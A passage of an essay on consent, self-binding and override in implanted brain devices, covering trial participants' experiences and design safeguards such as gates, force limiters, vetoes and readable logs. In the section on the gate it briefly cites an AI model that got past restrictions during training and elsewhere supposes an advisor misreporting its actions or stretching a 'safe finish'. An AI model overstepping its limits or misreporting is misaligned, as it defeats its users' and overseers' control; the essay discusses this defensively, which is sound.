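Richter's condition that the patient must be well informed could create the same problem if the device judged whether she met it, because the device could treat every refusal as a sign that she had not understood. Someone else would have to assess her understanding before the emergency, when there is time to talk to her. Richter cites earlier calls for criteria on when a device may override a person and when she may override it, but he does not supply a full set.

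If she is competent and has refused intervention, the device should let her fall, unless she had earlier committed to having such a refusal ignored. It could still make her grab the rail to protect someone else. If her brother were below her on the stairs, the fact that she accepted the risk to herself would not settle whether she could endanger him.

She might also allow the device to save her from falls, then shout "let go" as it grabs the rail. The advisor cannot tell whether she is startled or has noticed something its camera missed, such as a loose screw in the rail. Holding on saves her from a fall if she was only startled, but if the rail comes away from the wall, the advisor has ignored the only person who knew of the danger.

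## What a person can consent to before and after implantation

Weeks ago, the woman on the stairs allowed her advisor to save her from falls, but now she is shouting "let go". Which instruction it should follow depends partly on what she could validly agree to in advance. Consent to an ordinary operation covers an event that will be over in hours, while consent to an implanted advisor would have to cover years of movements chosen by software that may change long after the surgery.

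### Four conditions of valid consent

Medical ethics usually sets four conditions for valid consent. The person must receive the information that matters to the decision (disclosure) and understand it (understanding). She must also be able to weigh it and express a choice (capacity), and be free from undue pressure (voluntariness).

Disclosure is difficult because nobody can describe how the advisor will behave after a year of learning her habits, or after an update that its maker hasn't written yet. The retraining that Candrea and colleagues simulated unintentionally made false clicks about four times as frequent. The long-term risks of the hardware are uncertain too. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the evidence comes from small groups of patients who sometimes overlap between studies, with incomplete long-term follow-up. A surgeon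 could only guess at the woman's precise ten-year risk. But the maker can tell her the device's limits, such as which movements the stimulator stores, how much force it can apply and who can change either. She would then know the range of things the device could do, even though nobody could predict its behavior on a given day.

She may also follow every sentence of the consent form and still not understand what she is agreeing to. She may not realize that "The advisor picks the object you most probably want" means she will never get her phone if her habit of reaching for something else is strong enough. A doctor could test her understanding by describing an ordinary morning and asking her what the arm will do. If she expects it to fetch the phone, the doctor needs to explain further.

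Paralysis does not reduce a person's capacity to decide, but it can make a decision hard to express. This woman can speak, but someone with late-stage ALS may have to answer through the implant. If a chatbot drafts that person's replies, as Grok has done for Bradford Smith, it could end up wording their consent to more software. Asking for a plain yes or no, and repeating the question, would be safer. If the decoder misreads one answer in 20, and its errors are independent, it would turn "no" into "yes" three times in a row only once in 8,000 attempts. Errors in brain recordings tend to cluster, so the doctor should also swap the signals for "yes" and "no" between questions. A decoder stuck on one signal would then give contradictory answers.

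### When stimulation changes what the user wants

A user whose brain stimulator alters her wishes has to judge the device with wishes that it helped to produce.

Suppose a man gets a brain stimulator for depression. Before the operation he tells his doctors to lower the current if he becomes reckless. Six months later he is spending his savings, says he has never felt better and refuses the reduction. He gave the earlier instruction without knowing what life without depression would be like, but his refusal may be a symptom of too much current.

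His doctors could ask him to try a lower setting for a few days, then repeat the question. If he gives the same answer at both settings, they have good reason to accept it. If his answers differ, the comparison doesn't show which one to accept, because depression distorts judgement too. Ideally, he would have agreed before surgery on who decides in that case.

A change of mind is not always a fault in the device. Some writers covered in a review by Burwell and colleagues argued that patients tend not to worry about changes in identity, because chronic illness has already changed them so much. One researcher thought it would be "beyond arrogant" to refuse someone a BCI because it might change their identity. But the review covered devices that record from the brain, so the remark is less persuasive for a stimulator that acts on mood.

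### Permission for one movement, a class of movements, or a later override

The woman could give permission in three forms.

| Form | What she agrees to | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each movement | This reach, now | She can correct a wrong guess before her arm moves | She tires of answering and says "yes" out of habit |
| Standing consent | A class of movements, until further notice | Her arm moves without delay | The class includes movements she never pictured |
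| Self-binding | That the device may ignore a particular objection later | It protects her from a lapse she can foresee | Her later objection may be right |

If she makes 200 deliberate movements a day and each confirmation takes three seconds, she spends ten minutes a day confirming. That isn't much time, but the requests would interrupt every sip of a drink, and most people would soon stop listening to them.

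Standing consent solves this, but it makes the description of the permitted class of actions very important. The woman who let her advisor use the pharmacy's app had not thought about her thumbprint. If she lists what she allows and the device has to ask about everything else, then when she leaves something off the list, she gets a question instead of an unwanted payment. She can also combine the two forms, giving standing consent for moving things around on the table and having the device ask before it does anything she can't undo.

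### Asking to be overridden

Philosophers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement that holds a person to an earlier decision even if they later object. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement while they are well, asking to be treated during their next episode even if they refuse treatment then. Dutch law allows such declarations. Such a contract with an implanted advisor is still hypothetical.

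The case for self-binding rests on people's ability, in many cases, to foresee their own lapses. If the woman knows that she panics when something seizes her hand, a permission she can cancel by panicking won't protect her. A rule that always follows her latest decision would deny her protection she has good reason to want. People who have experienced such lapses often agree. In a British survey by Gergel and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, about four in five of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their views supported self-binding, mostly because illness distorts their thinking.

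But a person may know something when she objects that she did not know when she signed. Ulysses's crew, with wax in their ears, could not have heard him warn them about a rock. Consent to what others do to one's body is also normally revocable. A patient who signed a form on Monday can refuse the operation on Tuesday without showing that the new decision is wiser. A relative or an insurer may also have wanted the contract more than the person who signed it. And if the device's false alarms far outnumber her real slips, most of its overrides will be mistakes.

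Defenders of self-binding usually accept conditions that answer some of these objections:

- The person is competent and well informed when she makes the contract, and someone independent confirms this.
- She has been in the situation before and knows how she behaves in it.
- The contract names the trigger, the response and a time limit.
- Someone with no interest in the outcome decides whether the trigger has occurred.
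- She can cancel the contract while she is calm.

The stairs case meets most of these conditions, but an independent person would have no time to judge whether she is really falling. A very short time limit and a review after each incident would have to make up for that.

The psychiatric cases are also a poor guide to most uses of an implant, because those contracts take effect when illness has taken away the person's capacity to decide. The woman on the stairs still has that capacity but has had no time to use it. Her shout is probably a reflex, so a device that holds on for two seconds overrides very little. Suppose she has also told the advisor to stop her from phoning her former husband after midnight, whatever she says. At one in the morning she is sober, has thought about it for an hour and wants to call him. She may regret it, but she has changed her mind, and the device should let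 her. Self-binding is defensible for the second or two before she can think, or during an illness that takes away her judgement, but it is not a good way to hold a competent person to plans she has since rejected.

### A sample permission

A permission for the woman with the phone and the glass might look like this.

| Question | Terms |
|---|---|
| Which movements? | The advisor may reach for, grasp, lift and put down objects on the table. It must ask before it brings anything to her face, handles anything hot, or uses her hand to pay, sign or send a message. |
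| How may it choose? | If she names an object, it fetches that object. Otherwise it may use her habits, but it must ask unless one object is at least 20 percentage points more probable than any other. |
| Where? | At home, with the camera on. Anywhere else, it asks before each movement. |
| For how long? | Ninety days. After that it asks before each movement until she renews. |
| Who may change it? | Only she may widen it, and she must confirm the change on two separate days. Her clinician may reduce the current. The maker may repair faults but may not add movements or new reasons to move. |
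| How does it end? | "Stop" holds the arm still, "let go" opens the hand, and "permission off" ends everything in this table. Her carer can also switch off the stimulator. |
| Self-binding | If she slips on the stairs, the advisor may close her hand around the rail and hold it for up to two seconds even if she says "let go". "Rail loose" ends the hold at once. She can cancel this term at any time except during a slip. |

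Earlier, the advisor gave the glass a probability of 57 per cent and the phone 43 per cent. Under these terms, the 14-point gap would have required it to ask, and she would have got her phone.

When the permission expires, the implant goes back to asking, because switching the arm off would punish her for forgetting a date. "Stop" and "let go" are separate commands because a hand that opened on "stop" would drop a full cup. On the stairs, the command to release the rail is "rail loose", because a startled person might shout "let go" by reflex. This only partly solves the problem of the loose screw, since the phrase takes about a second to say and she has to remember it while falling.

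The maker's right to repair faults is the weakest term. An update that makes the advisor better at recognising glasses also changes which object it picks, and people could disagree about whether that is a repair or a new reason to move. The terms protect her only if something other than the advisor enforces them.

### Taking permission back

Consent that the woman cannot withdraw in practice is worth little, and an implant makes withdrawal difficult in several ways.

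She can switch the device off by voice or have someone else do it, but then she loses every movement it gives her, including the ones she wants. Burwell and colleagues found the same worry about device failures, where a sudden loss of function does more harm the more a person depends on the device. If she can refuse one kind of movement only by giving up all of them, she will probably tolerate many movements she doesn't want.

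The woman can refuse an update, though she may need it. After Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his recording implant in 2024, some of its electrode threads shifted and it worked less well. The company said it restored the performance by changing the software, according to Minfin's Ukrainian report *«Взула і забула»* (2026). The woman could accept a repair like that and still refuse an update that lets the advisor start movements by itself, but only if the maker offers the two separately and keeps supporting the old version.

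Removal is the most complete form of withdrawal, but it requires another operation. Some of the writers Burwell and colleagues reviewed asked whether the brain, or the user, would return to normal afterwards. A person may also lose a device she wants to keep.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, received a seizure-warning implant in the same trial as the six patients whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed. Entrevue reports that the manufacturer went bankrupt two years after her operation and that doctors removed the implant against her wishes. Medical ethicists have called the removal a possible violation of her fundamental rights. Removing an implant that nobody will maintain can be medically justified. But if a form signed before surgery commits a participant to removal at the end of a trial, it works like a Ulysses contract that mainly serves the sponsor, because she agrees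 to lose the device before she knows what it will mean to her.

Ian Burkhart, whose implant and electrode sleeve let him move his paralysed hand, lost the implant because of an infection. He was in a trial from 2014 to 2021, according to Battelle's *What It’s Like to Live With an Experimental Brain Implant* (2026). During the trial, the research team had trouble with funding. Entrevue reports that they told him they would have to remove the implant and put it back once they had the money, which would have meant two more brain operations. He kept it until 2021, when the infection developed where the cable entered his skull and surgeons had to remove the implant permanently. He had used the system only in laboratory sessions, but he still found it very hard to lose movements he had worked for years to regain.

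The infection was a medical reason to remove Burkhart's implant, but the earlier plan to take it out and put it back had nothing to do with his health. Leggett also lost hers for a non-medical reason, a bankruptcy. A person deciding whether to accept an implant therefore needs to know about the sponsor's finances as well as the surgeon's complication rate.

Most participants do not lose their implants this way. Minfin cites an international survey of specialists, which found that all trial participants kept their implants in two thirds of completed trials. Those who keep an implant may still have to find someone to look after it. The survey found that responsibility for later support fell most often on research teams, and less often on universities and sponsors. A research team can lose its grant or move to another city. *What Happens After a Neural Implant Study?* describes wide variation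 in what participants receive after a trial, and less agreement on how to end trials ethically than on how to run them.

### What people with implants recommend

Burkhart later founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group for people who have taken part in trials of implanted BCIs. On 10 November 2026 it published *OUR BCI*, which makes recommendations in 13 categories. The recommendations came out of a year of online discussions between the group's members and two Canadian academics, Amanda van Beinum and Jennifer Chandler. The members supplied the judgements, and the academics helped to organise and draft them.

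The document recommends that the BCI community teach possible participants, before they sign a consent form, how to assess a trial's credibility, clinical support, financial protections, data handling and plans for after it ends. Researchers should also put candidates in touch with people who have been through a trial. This would probably improve candidates' understanding more than a longer form would, because someone who has lived with an implant can describe daily life with it.

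The coalition also objects to health professionals who keep quiet about trials. Some may do so because they fear that mentioning a trial will sound like a recommendation. The document says that passing on information should not count as a recommendation, and that the choice belongs to the candidate. A doctor who doesn't tell a patient about a trial, in order to protect her from risk, has made the decision for her.

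The recommendations on what happens after a trial address the problems raised by the Leggett and Burkhart cases. According to Entrevue, researchers should commit to keeping devices working for a "reasonable period", give participants time to prepare for removal and set money aside for it. Minfin adds that sponsors should agree in advance who maintains the implant and who pays, and should consider letting people keep a device that helps them. Non-disclosure agreements should never stop a participant from talking to doctors, lawyers or regulators. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the coalition also wants participants to have access to their own brain data at any time.

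"Reasonable period" could mean six months or ten years, and a bankrupt company cannot keep its promise in either case. Money held by a third party would be better protection. The BCI Pioneers Coalition calls the document a first step and wants a binding code that ethics boards, funders and regulators can apply. Minfin reports that six members contributed. That is very few, but there were not many people to consult. The same article cites a count of at least 138 people who have ever received a BCI for long-term use.

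### Pressure from sponsors and employers

J. Galen Buckwalter, a member of the coalition, has seen how consent changes after implantation. He is 70 and has been almost completely paralysed from the chest down since he was 16. In January 2024 surgeons implanted six chips in his brain for a study by Caltech and the University of Southern California. He could move a cursor by thought from the first session, although the consent form he had signed promised no direct benefit.

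Later he asked for recordings of his own brain activity to use in a song, and a researcher refused. Some months after that, the team asked him to sign a new consent form. According to Antena 3's *Ale cui sunt gândurile tale?*, a Romanian account of reporting by the New York Times, the team presented it as a formality. He declined and asked for rights over his data. The next version stated that the data would no longer belong to him and that he should not take part if he had reservations. Under the study's rules, leaving would mean surgery to remove the chips.

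When Buckwalter took the matter to the ethics committees, Ralph Adolphs, the chair of Caltech's committee, suspended his sessions until he signed or the two sides agreed on new terms. Adolphs said the pause was meant to protect Buckwalter's rights and was not a penalty. He also had reason to be cautious about releasing the data, which insurers, for example, might misuse. Even if all of that is right, Buckwalter could have refused the first request for consent, in 2023, without losing anything he already had, while refusing the second puts at risk something he calls one of the most satisfying experiences of his life. If a sponsor wants new terms after surgery, the participant should be able to keep the old ones without losing the device.

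People can feel pressure to get a BCI without anyone in particular urging them to. Burwell and colleagues report a concern that people may seek one because of the stigma of disability, or because others regard disabled people as a burden. At work, if a worn or implanted device makes some employees faster, the rest could feel pressure to get one even if no manager orders it. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain–Computer Interfaces*, which deals with devices that extend ordinary abilities, recommends protecting the right to refuse and finds that coercion in competitive settings doesn't fall clearly under any current regulatory framework.

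The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) calls for bans in advance where people have no meaningful way to opt out, such as in workplace cognitive monitoring and prison control. A broad ban could harm the people with the most to gain. The woman with the phone and the glass might want her employer to pay for an advisor so that she can work. A better rule for her would allow the employer to pay but let only her decide what the advisor may do.

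### When a court makes the offer

In *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues (2021) imagine offering an offender parole on the condition that he or she accepts a closed-loop brain device. The device would detect brain activity that precedes an aggressive or sexual impulse and respond with stimulation. They think such devices would suit impulses that come and go, including urges to steal or start fires.

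They treat the offer as consensual in principle because the offender can decline, but they point out that his choice is very different from a patient's. The State makes the offer, and it may do so to protect other people. Whether this is undue pressure depends largely on what happens if he says no. The device gives him an additional option if he would otherwise serve the sentence he deserves, but the offer is a threat if the court sets a longer sentence to make the device attractive.

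Some offenders might want the device for their own reasons. Ligthart and colleagues describe a man whose rehabilitation has failed several times because of behaviour he regrets but can't stop. Suppressing the impulse could increase his autonomy if autonomy means control over one's own life, but a device used by the State would probably reduce it if autonomy means freedom from interference. His case is close to a Ulysses contract. One way to test whether the wish is his own would be to ask whether he would still accept the device if it didn't bring his release any closer.

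The device could also warn him of an urge and let him decide whether to suppress it, which would leave him more autonomy than if it acted by itself. Ligthart and colleagues suggest moving him gradually from automatic stimulation to his own decisions as his rehabilitation succeeds. They also argue that a device that acts only at certain moments interferes less than chemical castration, which courts have used and which suppresses arousal around the clock. The stimulation does interfere less, but the device has to monitor his brain all day to know when to act, and a probation officer might want to see the results.

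The right to withdraw is the hardest part of consent to preserve here. A patient who switches off her stimulator loses its benefits, but an offender who switches his off may go back to prison. He might agree sincerely in the first week and by the second year keep the device on only because he is afraid of prison. To keep his consent as free as it was at the start, the court would have to let him return to the sentence he would otherwise have served, without added punishment for changing his mind.

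## How designers can prevent override and make it visible

The woman with the phone and the glass can forbid her advisor from bringing anything hot to her face, but the ban protects her only if some part of the device blocks commands that would break it. Her implant is hypothetical, so the evidence for each safeguard comes from simpler devices: implants that only record, wearable stimulators and gloves, and laboratory robot arms.

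### A gate between the advisor and her muscles

An advisor with no direct connection to the stimulator can't lift the glass without sending a request to the gate, a small separate program that alone can switch on the current. The gate follows fixed rules, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. It blocks any movement that is not on the permitted list, whatever the advisor's reasons.

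This gate should work well against an advisor that goes beyond its task, provided the advisor can't bypass it. The OpenAI model that reached a public chatbot during training got past restrictions. A gate on its own chip, with rules the advisor can't rewrite, would be harder to bypass than one that runs as a program on the advisor's processor. But the gate can't stop false triggers, because when the decoder detects a reach she never attempted, the request looks just like a real one.

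The gate can also check the place and time. Research on laboratory systems that detect attempted movements for rehabilitation gives some support for time limits. *Induction of Neural Plasticity Using a Low-Cost Open Source Brain-Computer Interface* reports that comparable systems produce 0.5 to 2.8 false detections a minute when they run continuously, and suggests accepting commands only in set periods. Those rates would give 480 to 2,688 false detections over 16 waking hours. If the woman opened the gate for a total of two hours a day, there would be 60 to 336, though the arm would be no more reliable during those hours.

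Permissions also don't prevent misuse of a permitted movement. Pressing her thumb to the phone takes the same contraction whether it answers a call or approves a payment. To tell the two uses apart, the gate would have to read the screen, and the more it has to interpret, the harder it is to test.

### Announcing the movement and asking

After the gate approves a request, the device can announce the movement and wait before starting it, as the Chicago suit does before it stimulates a muscle. The person would learn much more from "Right hand, lifting the glass to your mouth" than from "I will move fingers and arm".

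If the implant asks the user to confirm a movement, she can stop a wrong guess before her arm moves. If she confirms through a separate channel, such as her voice, she can also stop a movement triggered by noise in the brain recording. If she confirmed through the same decoder, that noise might also register as her approval.

There is little evidence about how well the announcements work, because the Chicago team silenced them in its user study. Confirmation fails if the person with the implant says "yes" out of habit, and it takes too long when she slips on the stairs.

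### Capping the machine's share and its force

Once she has confirmed, the blending formula determines how much of the movement comes from the advisor. When the two commands point in opposite directions, her command prevails as long as

a < user speed / (user speed + machine speed)

A designer could keep the advisor's weight, a, just below 0.5 and never let the advisor's speed exceed hers. Her arm could then never move directly against her decoded command. If she attempted no movement, the advisor's top speed would be zero, so it could not move her arm while she dozed. These limits don't help when the decoder misreads her, because they protect the decoded command and not what she wants.

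A strict cap would also give up some of the benefit of shared control. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a robot arm that people controlled with scalp signals and eye movements to reach for a drink. With shared control, they gave an average of 9.4 commands instead of 28.9, and the part they had to guide took one minute instead of three. Wrong commands fell from 2.25 to 0.35 per task, partly because people gave fewer commands overall. She might therefore lift the cap for tasks such as being fed.

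An independent limiter circuit can measure the stimulator's output and keep it within set limits, whatever the software commands. It has to restrict the length and frequency of the pulses as well as the current, because longer pulses need less current to make a nerve fibre fire.

The limiter also needs sensors for force and joint angle, because the same current affects people differently and one factory setting would not suit everyone. Mueller and colleagues note that muscle stimulation can strain muscles or burn skin, and can cause uneven or excessive contractions depending on a person's muscle, fat and past injuries. A good limiter prevents these injuries even during an attack, as long as nobody can change its settings remotely. But it would not stop a gentle reach for the wrong object, because that movement stays within every limit. Joint limits and user preferences together improved the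 Chicago suit's plans, but that test did not measure injuries.

Mueller and colleagues also suggest borrowing passivity from control engineering. A passive device never gives out more energy than it has received and stored, which stops a robot from building up a violent movement while someone guides it. This woman puts no energy into her arm, so a strictly passive device could never lift it. The device's designers could instead limit the energy of each movement. Raising 2 kilograms of forearm and glass by 30 centimetres takes about 6 joules, so a limit of 10 joules would allow the lift but prevent a long struggle. The device would still need a speed limit, because 10 joules could swing the same weight at about 3 metres a second.

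### How far the hand travels before it stops

A veto has to work while the arm is already moving. If her hand moves at 0.5 metres a second and stopping takes 0.7 seconds, it travels

0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 metres, or 35 centimetres

In those 0.7 seconds, she has to notice the mistake and object, the device has to recognise her objection, and her muscles have to relax. A reach to a glass 40 centimetres away lasts only 0.8 seconds. Even if her hand starts in the wrong direction and she reacts at once, it stops just 5 centimetres short of the glass.

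The arm could move at no more than about 14 centimetres a second to limit the distance to 10 centimetres with the same veto, and every reach would take 2.8 seconds. A better compromise would be to move slowly for the first 10 centimetres and then speed up. The reach would take 1.3 seconds, and she would have 0.7 seconds to object before the arm sped up.

### Changing her mind before the movement starts

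People can also cancel a movement they are still preparing. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) measured how late they can do so. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review, describes the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer.

Ten people could press a floor button with one foot whenever they chose. They won a point if they pressed while a light was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red. At first, the light turned red at random times, and participants won about two thirds of the trials. Software then learned to recognise the EEG activity that preceded a press and turned the light red when it detected this activity. With this change, participants won only about a third of the trials.

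When the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active, participants could nearly always cancel the movement. When it changed later, they started to move, although in about 15 per cent of trials they stopped before pressing the button. In other trials they did not move, which could mean either that they cancelled early or that the software gave a false alarm. The researchers found a second brain signal of movement preparation in these trials, so at least some were real cancellations.

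The review says the limit probably varies from one movement to the next, and *Probing for Intentions* cites another method that puts it at about 130 milliseconds. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that people can also halt a movement after force has started to build in their muscles, if the force has not passed a certain threshold.

Suppose a stimulator detects the woman's brain preparing a movement 500 milliseconds before she would have moved, and moves her arm at once. She loses about 300 milliseconds in which she could still have changed her mind. The Berlin review warns against using such early signals to trigger any critical action. Designers could make the device wait for a sustained attempt to move, which would slow it down but give her more time to decide against the movement.

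### Voice, muscles and switches

Speech is the obvious veto for this woman. A small separate program can detect a spoken veto, as in the Chicago suit. False alarms matter little when it is safe to stop. If someone on television shouts "stop", she only has to ask for her drink again. But she can't say much with a spoon in her mouth, and the program may not detect her voice in a noisy room.

Users of the Chicago suit can also resist with their muscles, but she can't. This veto could work well for someone with a partial injury, though an involuntary spasm might look like resistance and stop a movement the person wants.

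A muscle too weak to move a finger may still produce a signal. *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* (Nassour, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) describes a powered glove designed with a man with ALS. In his right hand, he could move only the tip of his thumb, and only slightly. Sensors on his skin recorded his muscle activity, and software recognised 97.1 per cent of the grasps that a game prompted him to attempt. The glove let him feed himself. A person with ALS could use a similar signal to refuse a movement, but the disease would keep weakening the signal.

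A physical switch can cut the implant's power without relying on software, so it works even if an attacker controls the advisor. The switch has to be somewhere the user can operate it without the hand that the advisor moves, such as beside the head or chin, because the advisor could keep that hand from reaching it.

### Brain signals that follow an error

An error-related potential is an electrical response in the brain when a person perceives a mistake, whether her own or a machine's. It occurs without deliberate effort, so a device might use it to stop an arm without requiring her to speak or move.

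Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 studies in which people worked with robots. All took place in laboratories, and average accuracy in detecting error-related potentials ranged from 54 to 87.2 per cent. One study examined whether the signal could trigger an emergency stop, but only by analysing recordings afterwards. Accuracy also varies between people. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports a range of 73 to 98 per cent in an earlier test with a real robot.

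Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, tested error detection with a moving robot arm. Fifteen volunteers steered the arm by moving their own right hand. In 30 per cent of trials, the robot unexpectedly stopped and rose by 5 centimetres. The software had to detect the brain's response without knowing when the error would occur, and returned control to the participant when it succeeded. It detected the error in 70 per cent of the trials with errors, and 86.8 per cent of the correct trials passed without a false alarm.

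In everyday use, most alarms would be false. Suppose the woman makes 200 reaches a day and two go wrong. At those rates, the software would catch one or two of the bad reaches and needlessly interrupt 26 good ones. It would also be slow, because Lopes-Dias and colleagues trained it on brain activity between 0.30 and 0.75 seconds after the error. By the end of that window, a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second has travelled 37.5 centimetres, and the device hasn't yet started to stop it.

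The error signal may be weaker in the people who need it. *Feel Your Reach* describes a follow-up in which eight people with spinal cord injuries had weaker and more varied signals, on average, than eight people without injuries. The participants with clear signals still did better than chance. Laboratory figures may also include activity that a paralysed user would not produce. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button only when they noticed an error, so part of the recorded difference may come from the press.

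Achanccaray and colleagues found that error signals weaken when people are bored or have a demanding mental task, so someone watching television while her device feeds her might lose much of this veto. The veto would work better alongside another one. In one of the studies they review, people supervised a robot that chose where to drill. The software detected error signals with only 54 per cent accuracy, but it also read hand gestures from muscle signals, and the robot ended up at the right target 97.3 per cent of the time.

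The most relevant evidence from implants comes from *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained software to recognise motor cortex activity that occurred when a cursor was moving away from its target. Three people with spinal cord injuries then used the software live, and it reduced the cursor's speed to 30 per cent whenever it detected an error. All three found the task easier, including a man with no voluntary movement below the neck, although the improvement in their scores varied.

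The relevant brain activity began to change up to 80 milliseconds before the cursor went off course, so this method could be much faster than scalp recordings. If it slowed a hand from 0.5 to 0.15 metres a second, the hand would travel 7.5 centimetres in half a second instead of 25. But these were errors in decoding, and during them the motor cortex also carried less information about where the person wanted to go. The software may partly have detected unclear commands, so it might miss an override in which the person's command is clear and the advisor chooses something else. Gontier and colleagues also had to recalibrate it every day.

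### A veto for someone who cannot speak or move

A person with late-stage ALS may still be able to move her eyes. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), users could look away to cancel a wrong command while the software was decoding it. Accuracy averaged 86 per cent but varied widely between users. The paper attributes this accuracy partly to looking away and partly to software that reduced the effect of single errors. The method cancels a choice rather than halting an arm that is already moving, but a device could use the same gesture for both. She would then have to keep watching her hand, because even a glance at a visitor would stop it.

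If the user also loses control of her eyes, she can veto a movement only through brain signals. Leinders and colleagues studied a woman who could call her carers by attempting to move her hand, but this took about a minute and a half. An error-related potential is faster, but it would miss too many unwanted movements to be the only veto.

A safer design would move the arm only while she kept trying to move it, so that it stopped by default when she stopped trying. Suppose the decoder checks ten times a second and detects a real attempt 95 per cent of the time, with each miss independent of the others. If the arm stopped at the first miss, nearly two in three two-second reaches would be interrupted. If it stopped only after three misses in a row, about one reach in 450 would be interrupted, but each deliberate stop would take another fifth of a second.

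Errors in brain recordings cluster, so the real figures would be worse. A decoder stuck on "attempting" could also keep the arm moving, as the false signals during Leinders and colleagues' night recordings suggest, so the gate should end every movement after a few seconds unless she starts a new one. If she has no other dependable veto, the gate should also block any movement that could seriously hurt her in that time.

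### Stopping without dropping the cup

Designers also have to specify what the device does once it detects a veto. Cutting the current makes the muscles go slack, which can be more dangerous than finishing the movement.

| Situation | If the current stops at once | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| She is holding a cup of hot tea | Her hand opens and the tea spills | Keep the grip, lower the cup to the table, then open the hand |
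| A man with a spinal stimulator is halfway through a step | His leg may give way | Put the foot down and support the leg until he is steady |
| Her hand is touching a hot pan | It may stay there, because she can't pull it away | Lift the hand clear, then stop |
| Her hand is squeezing her brother's wrist | The grip relaxes | Cut the current at once |

Mueller and colleagues call for fail-safes in devices such as exoskeletons, but the right one depends on what the person is doing. If the person is holding a cup of tea, the device needs enough reserve power to put it on the table within a few seconds, because holding a position uses power and stimulated muscles tire quickly.

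Any movement after "stop" would fail the test of currency unless she had agreed to it beforehand. She could approve a short list of finishing movements, each with a time limit, such as three seconds to put down a cup. The gate should choose from that list, because if the advisor could decide what counted as a safe finish, it might classify continuing the task as safe.

### A record she can read

Some unsanctioned movements feel normal, so she may discover them only from a record. An entry for a mistaken reach to the glass might look like this.

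| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Her brain signals | Favoured the phone three to one |
| Her habits | Favoured the glass four to one |
| The advisor's choice | Glass, 57 per cent |
| Permission used | "Fetch what I most probably want" |
| Veto | "Stop" 0.3 seconds after the hand began to move |
| Result | The hand stopped 0.4 seconds later, after another 20 centimetres |

The entry shows that her habits outweighed her brain signals, which she could not have known from watching her hand. If she had forbidden the use of habits, the entry would also prove the breach. The gate and the limiter should write the record, since the advisor might misreport its own actions.

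Few people would read 200 entries a day, so a weekly summary could show how often the advisor chose something other than what her signals favoured, how often she said "stop" and how long the arm took to stop. The record can't prevent a movement, and it contains the decoder's estimate of what she wanted, which may be wrong. It would also reveal much about her private life, so she should control who sees it.

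Serious incidents, such as her hand gripping for two seconds after "let go", should be reported beyond her own device because other people with the same software may be at risk. Before installing an update, the maker should also tell her how it will change what her arm does. "Your arm may move without a command four times as often" would be more useful to her than "Improved detection". The maker could estimate that rate by running the new software on her old recordings, as Candrea and colleagues did with their click detector.

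### Marking the machine's movements

Before she accepts the device, she needs to know how well it performs when she is not trying to use it. Mueller and colleagues want formal reporting of what each system can do to a body and where its limits are, and they note that no standards exist for this. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* proposes measuring brain-controlled exoskeletons by accuracy, rate of false triggers, response time and stability of control. Her report should also give the stopping distance at full speed and the effect of a power failure. The false-trigger rate should come from whole days of use because, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the risk builds up over hours and days.

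During a movement, the device can signal that the machine is acting, for example with a sound or a vibration. A user with no feeling in her forearm would not notice a vibration there, so it might have to be on her neck. The tingle of stimulation through the skin is already a crude signal, but implanted electrodes could remove it.

Designers sometimes make a device's control harder to notice, as Kasahara and colleagues did when they masked the tingling. For a person who has been paralysed for years, a movement that feels like her own may be the best thing about the device, and a buzz with every sip would spoil it. Mueller and colleagues want smooth transitions between human and machine control, but they also want users to remain aware of what the system is doing.

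The conflict is smaller if the signal marks the machine's choices rather than its force. A signal for force would sound during every movement, so she would learn nothing from it. If it sounded only when the advisor chose the object or acted against her decoded command, a reach she had chosen could still feel natural. She might also want to decide whether other people can notice the signal. A light on her wrist could show her brother that she didn't mean to ignore his call, but it would also draw attention to her disability.

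### Testing the proposals against the causes

Mueller and colleagues describe a kill switch on every such device as a "relatively easy first step". They treat it as part of a broader right to object, which includes refusing a device that would "fix" someone who doesn't want to be fixed. The workshop did not test these proposals. The table applies them to the five causes of unsanctioned control.

| Cause | Kill switch | Formal reporting | Right to object |
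|---|---|---|---|
| False triggers | Ends a long movement, but is too late for a twitch | Shows how often they happen before she accepts the device | Lets her refuse a device with too many |
| Movements she decided against | Usually too late | Can show how early the device acts | Lets her insist on a later trigger |
| An advisor that exceeds its task | Works if she notices | Gives the arm's limits, but not everything the advisor might try | Lets her exclude kinds of movement |
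| Overruling her for her own good | Works if the advisor cannot delay or disable it | Reveals a fixed rule, but may miss a learned habit | Makes her refusal count |
| Control by someone else | Works if it bypasses the software | Shows who can change the settings | Helps against an employer, but not a hacker |

The kill switch shuts down every movement at once, which could make her drop whatever she is holding. It should trigger the same safe finishing movements as "stop" if the rest of the device still works, and cut the power only if it doesn't. Mueller and colleagues add that people must be able to easily find out that they can take back control. She should practise the veto while her arm is moving, because reading about it won't show her how far her hand travels before the veto takes effect.

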